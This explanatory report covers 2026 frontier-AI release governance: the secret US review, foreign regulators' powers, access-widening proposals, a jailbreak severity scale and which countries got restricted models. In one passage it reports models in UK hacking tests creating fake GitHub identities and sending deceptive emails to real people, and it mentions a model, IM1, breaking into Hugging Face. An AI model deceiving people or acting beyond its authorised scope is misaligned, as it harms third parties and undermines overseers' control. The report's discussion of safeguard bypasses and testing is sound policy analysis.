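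Criticism has come from the other side of politics too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. He also called it de facto licensing.

The White House is right that the review is not legally a licence, because a company could release a covered model without submitting it and break no law. But the Commerce Department can still impose export controls by letter, and a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days would be taking a large risk by declining a review. If a company openly declined one and released its model anyway, the government's response would be the clearest test of whether reviews are voluntary in practice.

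In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than licensing. Under a typical licensing law, applicants know what they must show and receive a formal decision they can challenge in court. The August framework sets a 30-day time limit, but its criteria are vague and there may be no decision to appeal.

### Who gains from secrecy

In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the effort was led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. Several senators had already written to ask for information. Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained in August that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

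The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. They have seen the rules and can plan launches around them, whereas the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Many small developers will never have a model strong enough to be covered, so the review won't delay them. The disadvantage is greatest for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, because the company, its investors and its customers all have to guess whether its next model will count as state-of-the-art.

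Businesses that use AI face a similar problem. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can repair its systems before its competitors have seen the model, and may also learn how to build products with it. Without published criteria, a bank that is not chosen cannot tell whether it failed a security check, applied too late or lacked the right contacts. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

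Security is a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret. The June order classifies the benchmark for hacking ability. If its questions became public, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, making the results less informative. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. If the exact threshold were public, a company could aim just below it. Details of where the government stores unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal one.

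The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the rest of the framework, including what makes an organisation eligible to be a trusted partner, how long each stage lasts and how to contest a decision. The White House showed the framework to staff from several competing companies, so it is unlikely to be as sensitive as the benchmark. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not even disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

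### Bills in Congress

Two bills would give Congress a say. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan says that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian body to do this work so that outsiders can scrutinise it, which they could not do if the security agencies kept it secret. That would be a large change from the June order, under which the director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

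Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems he raises. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He would apply the same limits to any restriction on open-weight models, whatever law the government used.

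A power to stop a company from releasing a model would have done nothing about IM1, which was already running inside OpenAI. To deal with a model like that, the government would need the power to halt a company's internal use or training, which is far more intrusive. No "kill switch" can shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own legislation in November. By early December Congress had passed no law of this kind, so a binding federal order against a release would still have to rely on older powers such as export controls.

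### How the autumn models reached users

The strongest models of autumn 2026 reached the public without a repeat of the June shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are all publicly available. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it.

It is hard to tell how long the government spent reviewing any of these models, or whether it reviewed them all. No reported part of the framework requires companies to disclose when they submit a model, and Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention a government review. OpenAI disclosed in August that the first version of Astra might reach the company's Critical level for hacking, and had released it by 9 September. Less than six weeks passed between the two, which could have been enough time for a 30-day review but doesn't show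 that one took place. OpenAI could also have given officials the model before August.

For most work, the public misses little by using Fable 5.2 instead of Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The restrictions matter much more in hacking and some areas of biology. Anthropic's scores in those fields also show how quickly restricted abilities spread to public models with safeguards.

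| Anthropic's test | Mythos 5.1 (vetted users) | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 (vetted users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 is available to the public, and without its safeguards it is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to a small set of vetted organisations. Someone who fully bypassed the safeguards would therefore have a stronger model than Glasswing's members had not long before. Preventing misuse now depends more on whether the safeguards work and less on who has an account, although Anthropic still gives the newest abilities to vetted users first.

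Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. People outside an approved organisation still cannot use it, however skilled they are. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default, which may exclude a hospital or law firm that cannot let a supplier store its records. The company is working on a system that would run the same checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, security customers with an existing exemption from data storage can keep it, but this does not help new applicants.

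### What other governments can order

The United States is unusual because it has no law on releasing frontier models but has forced a company to withdraw two of them. Other authorities differ in how much legal power and practical influence they have.

| Authority | Approval before public release | Strongest power over a model run as a service | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Not required by law; voluntary review of up to 30 days | Export controls, as in June | Hacking |
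| European Commission | Not required | Restriction or withdrawal from the EU market, and fines | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Required in practice for public services | Refusal to accept a filing, or suspension of the service | Mainly content, including political content |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Not required | None; it tests by agreement | Weapons, hacking, loss of control |

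The European Commission has the most clearly defined powers. The EU's AI Act already required providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such duties. It can demand documents and then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

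The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or reduce the fine. When the US government asks an American company to delay a release, the company also faces pressure to comply, but there is no published list of penalties, and the company has no comparable way to appeal to a court unless the government issues a formal order.

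The Commission's powers are weaker before a model is released. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act against a model like IM1. The Commission also doesn't approve models in advance, so a dangerous one could be available for weeks before an evaluation is finished.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They must also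 prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled.

Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination or commercial wrongdoing, so passing is little evidence of whether a model can hack a bank. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The rules are therefore a poor guide to whether China would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights for the rest of the world to download.

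Britain has one of the most experienced testing institutes, AISI, but no power to block a release. AISI depends on developers for access, and its tests carry risks. During its hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards to see what they could do without them. It has since begun building stronger network controls and live monitoring. The episode is a good argument for the high-security environments in the American framework, since any government that tests models this way could cause the harm it is trying to prevent.

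On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could reach the governments of nearly all frontier developers if they consent to it. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so AISI will probably go on testing by invitation for some time.

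## 2026 proposals for when access should widen

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published no test for when the restriction should end. The US government has kept the criteria for its reviews secret. During 2026, several people and organisations proposed rules for when access should widen. Most draw on a few basic tests.

### Five candidate tests

Under the simplest rule, a developer may release a model widely if its dangerous abilities stay below a threshold. Testers switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and plenty of time, and see what it can do. The developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory with enough access can run these tests, though the tests can miss an ability. Once a model has crossed the threshold, something else has to justify wider access, because a finished model doesn't become less capable while its developer waits.

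One proposal is to widen access once a model's safeguards are strong enough. Testers can measure how many hours or dollars an attacker needs to break them, and the developer can release the model if the amount exceeds a stated minimum. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use.

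A model can survive such a test and still have many jailbreaks left to find. Before Fable 5's launch, people hunting for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such people found one every 333 hours on average, a 1,000-hour search would still find none about 5 per cent of the time (e^(−3)), so the result only just rules out that rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the public would find about 300 in 100,000 hours of trying. The true number could also be zero. But a single technique posted online can reduce the effort of an attack to almost nothing, so testing has to continue after release.

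A developer can also hold a model back until defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. The measure would be the share of serious flaws for which maintainers have written patches and users have installed them. Maintainers know about their own software, and Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, could add up their figures, but the total would leave out flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic points out in its guide to Fable 5's cyber safeguards that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its patch. Organisations that install patches late may therefore become less safe during the defenders' head start.

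Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone with access to the models being compared can check by giving them the same tasks, as Anthropic did when it repeated Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 on weaker models. Anthropic also applies this test to individual requests, using classifiers that aim to block Fable 5 from searching for flaws that other widely available models could not find. The classifiers are more lenient about searches for other flaws. As other public models improve, Fable 5 should be able to help with more searches without a new release decision.

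The availability test fails if one careless developer lowers the standard for everyone, a danger Stelling and colleagues saw in company policies that measure risk relative to competitors. Small increases in marginal risk can also add up. It matters, too, who can use the other model, since a rival's model available only to vetted banks is of little help to criminals.

The broadest test compares the benefits of wider access with the harm that would remain despite the safeguards. Unlike the others, it directly counts what people lose while a developer withholds a model. A regulator would have to estimate how many attacks defenders would prevent with the model and how many more attacks criminals would carry out. Both estimates would be very uncertain, and a company that profits from release has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. The people who benefit may also not be the people who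 are harmed, so a net benefit doesn't show that the release is fair.

A workable rule would probably combine these tests. A model below the capability threshold could go straight to the public. A more capable model would need safeguards that meet a stated minimum, and defenders would get access first in case the safeguards failed. If attackers could already get an equally capable model elsewhere, that would be a reason to shorten the defenders' head start. Comparing benefits and harms could help when the other tests conflict.

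### A scale for grading jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 in June was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and neither the companies nor the government had a common way to describe it. When the model returned, Anthropic outlined a grading scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It then published a fuller draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

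- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

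If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find this flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

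By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably rank at or near the bottom of the scale, since weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it proposed the scale just after it had lost its best product for 18 days over the bypass. Officials also had to consider what else the method might unlock. The scale handles this badly. A capability gain of zero ends the calculation before anyone scores breadth, so an assessor would have to decide to raise the level.

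The scale grades jailbreaks and doesn't determine when access should widen, but a release rule could use it, for instance by requiring that a model have no known, unfixed jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. Anthropic has made a narrower promise. It will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

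In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system based on similar factors. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the established scoring system for software flaws. If governments accepted a shared scale, they could announce in advance the level at which they would act.

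### Outside assessors for the US review

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes keeping the review that President Trump ordered in June but changing who checks the models and who qualifies for early access. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but nobody outside the government validates the result.

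The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. It suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation based this proposal on FedRAMP, which authorises the cloud services that federal agencies use.

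This would make the review more independent of the companies than of the government. The research centres depend on federal contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. A second team could still catch technical mistakes, such as a model scoring low only because it lacked the right tools. The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources. Assessors would have to work alongside the agencies during the government's 30 days with a model, or the agencies would have less time with it.

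The federation also recommends that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Organisations would qualify based on their function, so a small water company might get early access even if it had no contacts in Washington. Publishing the criteria should be fairly easy, since they needn't reveal anything about the classified benchmark, but they would not determine when the partners' head start should end.

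In September, the same think tank, the Federation of American Scientists, had complained more broadly in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety still rely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The paper calls for a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

### Access in three tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, would let public bodies such as national AI safety institutes decide who can use which models. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone can download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, requires registration, identity checks and monitoring, which become stricter as the models become more capable. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations can use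 these models, for vetted purposes, and the provider records how they are used.

Assessors would place a model on four axes, each of which indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest result would decide:

*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the possible consequences in the field where people will use the model, and S combines the model's declared use with its safety record. Suppose a laboratory assistant is in Tier 2 on every axis except autonomy. If it can run for days with authority to order supplies, its autonomy could be rated Tier 3, which would put the whole system in Tier 3. Its developer could not avoid this by declaring that the assistant was for education.

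The autonomy axis could restrict far more systems than Toh and Jain's examples of defence, aviation and finance suggest. Its levels run from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. A system at level 3 works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, which is already enough to push it towards Tier 3. Many ordinary programming agents worked this way by late 2026.

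It is also unclear how the tiers would treat models with strong safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5's classifiers block most dangerous requests. If assessors judged the underlying model, both would be in Tier 3 and the public would lose Fable 5. If they judged what users can get from each system, Fable 5 might belong in Tier 2. Good safeguards can give a system the broadest access its tier allows, but they cannot offset a high result on another axis. The choice of what to judge would therefore matter more to most users than anything else in the proposal.

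Toh and Jain also express breadth of access as a number *X*, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. Risk rises with *X* because control weakens as access broadens. A regulator would set a maximum tolerable risk and allow the largest *X* that keeps the expected risk below it. The calculation leaves out benefits, so the rule would forbid giving a model to 1,000 more hospitals if that pushed the risk slightly above the limit, even if it also prevented many attacks.

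Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models puts capability in fewer hands. They would limit this by keeping Tier 2 broad and letting vetted researchers and auditors into Tier 3. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs anyway.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November that AI legislation cover five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of progress across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable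 risk to the public.

That power would extend to training and internal use, and companies would also have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began either. These rules could cover a model like IM1, which broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had never released it. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, his company had received an order that gave no details of the threat.

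The proposed speed limit, which attracted much of the attention, would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days and notes that Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 days for itself. The limit would not delay public release, so the public could be using a model while its developer was still waiting to use it for research.

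Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power as a way to control the pace of the whole industry. An agency would block models that crossed a threshold without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes this power and the testing rules together as something close to a licence to train. Thresholds would reward better safeguards by letting companies that had them proceed, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike. But thresholds rely on tests that can detect when a model has crossed them.

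Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, is more specific about evaluators and proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The Decoder reports that evaluators would not be allowed financial ties to the developer, and that Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. This would address the federation's complaint that companies choose the vendors that test them.

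Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability just because it had followed the rules. Liability gives a company a reason to fix a danger that the official tests missed. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the proposals. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a professor of public affairs told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's. They want shared limits on AI capability that rise only as developers prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that they don't say who would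 enforce them.

### How the proposals differ

| | Jailbreak scale | Federation of American Scientists | Three tiers | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers restriction | A serious jailbreak | The NSA's classified hacking benchmark | A high result on any of four axes | Unacceptable risk to the public, or crossing a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Who judges | Developers for now, with a shared scale for talking to governments | Research centres assess and federal agencies decide | Independent public bodies | Government agencies or licensed testers; the government can block |
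| Time limit | None, but an immediate start on the most severe cases | Keeps the order's 30 days of government access | None | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successors |
| What becomes public | The scale | Criteria for trusted partners | Criteria, required evidence and access conditions | Serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to evaluators or regulators |
| Appeal | No procedure; assessors can raise a level but not go below the calculated minimum | Not one of its two recommendations | No procedure | A defined administrative process |

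A review with a time limit also needs a rule for what happens if the evaluators miss the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June proposal, under which evaluators could not block a release and the developer could go ahead once the deadline had passed. An overworked evaluator would then approve models by default. If developers instead had to wait for a decision, an overworked or hostile agency could block a model by doing nothing. One compromise would be to widen access by one step at the deadline, say from 50 organisations to 500, while the evaluators finished.

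The institute also found that OpenAI described the legal structure, especially the override of state laws, in far more detail than the thresholds and measurements that everything else depended on. The tiered model has a similar weakness, because it gives a formula for the maximum risk but no numbers to put into it.

Appeals would be more useful if NIST published the criteria for trusted partners, because a utility that the government turned down could then argue that it met them. A developer would find it harder to dispute a "covered" label, because the benchmark behind the label would still be secret.

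### A head start in numbers

How much a head start achieves depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model reveals a set of flaws on day 0, and that organisations with access to it have a share e^(−*T*/90) still unrepaired after *T* days, which makes their average repair time 90 days. Organisations without access take three times as long, so their unrepaired share is e^(−*T*/270).

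| Day | Still unrepaired, with access | Still unrepaired, without access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72% | 89% |
| 90 | 37% | 72% |
| 120 | 26% | 64% |
| 180 | 14% | 51% |

If the developer releases the model on day 180, attackers who get it then can still use 14 per cent of the flaws at organisations that had early access and 51 per cent at the others. If a rival releases an equally capable model on day 120 and attackers can misuse it, they can use 26 and 64 per cent respectively from that day, whether or not the first developer keeps waiting. Restricting the first model until day 180 would then mainly deprive defenders of a tool, unless they can use the rival's model too.

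In this example, giving more defenders access helps more than waiting longer. The slower organisations would need 360 days to get down to 26 per cent of their flaws, which the faster ones do in 120. If the slower ones got access on day 60 and then worked at the faster pace, 41 per cent of their flaws would remain on day 120, compared with 64 per cent without access. This assumes that lack of access is what slows them down, which would not be true of a hospital with nobody to install patches.

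Early results from Project Glasswing suggest that an average of 90 days may be optimistic for open-source software. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them, or 6 per cent when less serious flaws are included. If the reports went out evenly over the 45 days after Anthropic's announcement, these figures fit average repair times of about 145 days for serious flaws and about a year for the larger group. Both estimates are too long if most reports went out late in the period or if Anthropic missed some repairs. Anthropic also gave an average of two weeks for serious flaws, but this early average counts only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slow ones.

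The assumption about the rival may also be optimistic. Day 120 is close to the four-to-five-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. If attackers could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, they would have reached nearly the same ability on day 21. In this example, 79 per cent of flaws in the faster group and 93 per cent in the slower group would remain on that day.

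### Objections to fixed criteria

Users may discover dangerous abilities that the tests missed. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on their prompts and connected tools. A model that passes its tests may therefore become more dangerous later, even if its weights haven't changed.

For a hosted model, the developer can treat a passing test result as temporary, repeat the tests when better tools appear, and narrow access if the results change. Withdrawing a model harms customers who rely on it, so the developer should announce at launch what would lead to withdrawal. None of this works for open weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs. Before publishing weights, developers should at least retrain the model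 as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and leave a wide margin for abilities they have missed.

Another objection is that fixed delays help rivals. A company that waits 60 days loses sales, and a competitor that doesn't wait may overtake it. A law could make every developer in a country wait without changing which of them is ahead, but foreign developers can still catch up. To address worries about China, Amodei proposes blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, protecting model weights, and cracking down on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument depends on the controls working, and Anthropic would benefit from anything that holds back its Chinese competitors.

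A head start could instead end at a set event, such as when defenders have repaired a stated share of the flaws or attackers can get an equal model elsewhere. This would avoid the useless 60 days in the example. However, a careless company could then end everyone's head start by releasing its own model early. If that happened, the first developer could immediately open its model to all verified defenders while keeping its safeguards for the public. That would help defenders catch up without giving attackers a second model to misuse.

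Vetting also favours large organisations. If applying for access and meeting the security requirements cost $50,000, a clinic with $1 million in annual revenue would spend 5 per cent of it, while a hospital group with $1 billion would spend 0.005 per cent. A large company can also document its responsibilities more easily than a volunteer who maintains an important program. The federation's function-based criteria would help the volunteer if maintaining software counted as a function.

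Some small organisations don't need their own access. One vetted security firm could use a restricted model to scan the systems of hundreds of clinics, which would only have to install the fixes. The clinics would then depend on the firm's prices and priorities, but this is probably the fastest way to help organisations without security staff. OpenAI's identity checks already offer skilled individuals a cheaper way to get access.

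## April to December 2026: countries outside the restricted releases

Vetting also favours organisations in certain countries. All the launch partners Anthropic named for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were American. By June, organisations in at least 14 more countries were due to join them, but most countries have never appeared on any published list. Anthropic has named few of its partners, so much of what is known comes from journalists' sources.

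### Who had access, and when

The AIEONME Foundation, in *Claude Mythos: The Model Too Dangerous to Release*, complains that none of the launch partners came from the Global South. This is true of the 11 named partners, but all are headquartered in the United States, so the list had no European or Japanese members either. The foundation, which writes from a Latin American viewpoint, also claims that the 40 or more other early users included nobody from Latin America, Africa or Asian countries not allied with the United States. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic didn't name those organisations in its announcement.

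The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* describes the early users of Mythos as largely American companies. Until shortly before June, the only known exception was Britain's AISI.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded its restricted release to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, but did not name the countries. A source named 14 new ones to the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one usually counted as part of the Global South. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, so it leaves out Singapore, where people use AI more than almost anywhere else.

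There may be no other countries to name. The new group included American companies such as Okta. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, also lists the British telecoms company BT among the reported additions. Adding the United States and Britain to the 14 countries makes 16, which fits the description "more than 15" and is about one in twelve UN members.

A country also counts if a single organisation there has access. In Belgium, for example, the June group included Swift, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades. Their access helps protect banks in many countries but does little for Belgian hospitals.

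| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Places outside the US named as having access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Britain (AISI) |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200, once the new ones passed security checks | Britain and the 14 countries above, plus NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | No customers | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies | None |
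| July | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations and the first foreign ones | Britain (AISI) |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Some vetted American organisations | None |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Organisations and individuals accepted into a three-tier programme | None |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified security teams, now including the US public sector | None |

The September entry comes from *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. If the post is accurate, foreign partners that had regained access to Mythos 5 over the summer were a version behind the Americans by autumn.

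Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October programme, which puts Glasswing's members in its top tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). An electricity company outside the United States that wants the fewest restrictions therefore needs approval from US officials. The lower tiers are easier to enter, but Anthropic's data-retention rule could exclude a bank whose regulator forbids storing records abroad.

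On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced the most recent expansion, which allowed verified US government security teams to use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for the US public sector. In early December, defenders outside the US could apply to the general programme, but there was no public record of which countries' applicants had been accepted.

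### What governments and banks asked for

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that on 16 April Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe said British banks would get access the following week. They still did not have it six weeks after the model first caused concern. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on trial but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". The US government had not yet issued any order about Mythos. If Bailey was right, US officials were already influencing which foreigners got access in the spring, when Anthropic appeared to be choosing for itself.

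By July some banks in Britain had Mythos, but they were mainly the British operations of American lenders. Seers reports this in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, citing Harriet Rees, the finance ministry's "AI champion" for banking. The head of one of Britain's largest banks still had no date for access. An American bank's London office could therefore check its systems with a tool that a British competitor could not get. In a speech on 14 July, Bailey again asked the United States for a more cooperative approach, because no country can cut itself off from systems that cross borders.

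The EU negotiated as a bloc. Its officials visited San Francisco in late May to discuss joining Project Glasswing, and the Financial Times reported on 2 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost its access within days because of the American export order.

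Japan's three largest banks were promised access to Mythos through the US Treasury. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho learned during a visit by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that they would have the model within two weeks. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced this on 22 May, together with a working group of 36 organisations, including the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if access arrived on time, the June shutdown followed about a week after the deadline. According to PixelMind AI, Japan's financial regulator told company boards to keep open the option of suspending their systems if attackers got such a model first.

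In India, private companies were the first to ask for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that in April One97 (which owns the payments service Paytm), Razorpay and Pine Labs were among those that wanted to test their own systems with it. The government and technology companies also held talks with US officials. Business Today (2026) relays a report that access would go to the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and to CERT-In, the government's cyber-emergency team. None of the three payment companies is on that list. Infosys and Tata write software for clients around the world, so choosing them would fit Anthropic's preference for organisations whose code many others depend on.

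Canadian regulators held meetings about the model in April, around the time US officials held an emergency meeting with the heads of large American banks. Canada was on the June list, though the Financial Times named no Canadian organisation.

The AIEONME Foundation says Latin America has no named partner and no Anthropic office, so organisations there would have to apply through American sales channels and pay in dollars. It wants the region's governments to seek seats in international talks on AI safety and spend more on cyber defence. Its paper doesn't mention any Latin American organisation that applied and was refused, so the paper is better evidence that Anthropic didn't look for partners there than that Anthropic turned any away.

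Access in Britain, Japan and India depended partly on the US government. Japan's finance minister could raise the issue with Bessent in person. A small country that trades little with the United States is less likely to get such a meeting, even if its banks badly need the tool.

### The June shutdown from abroad

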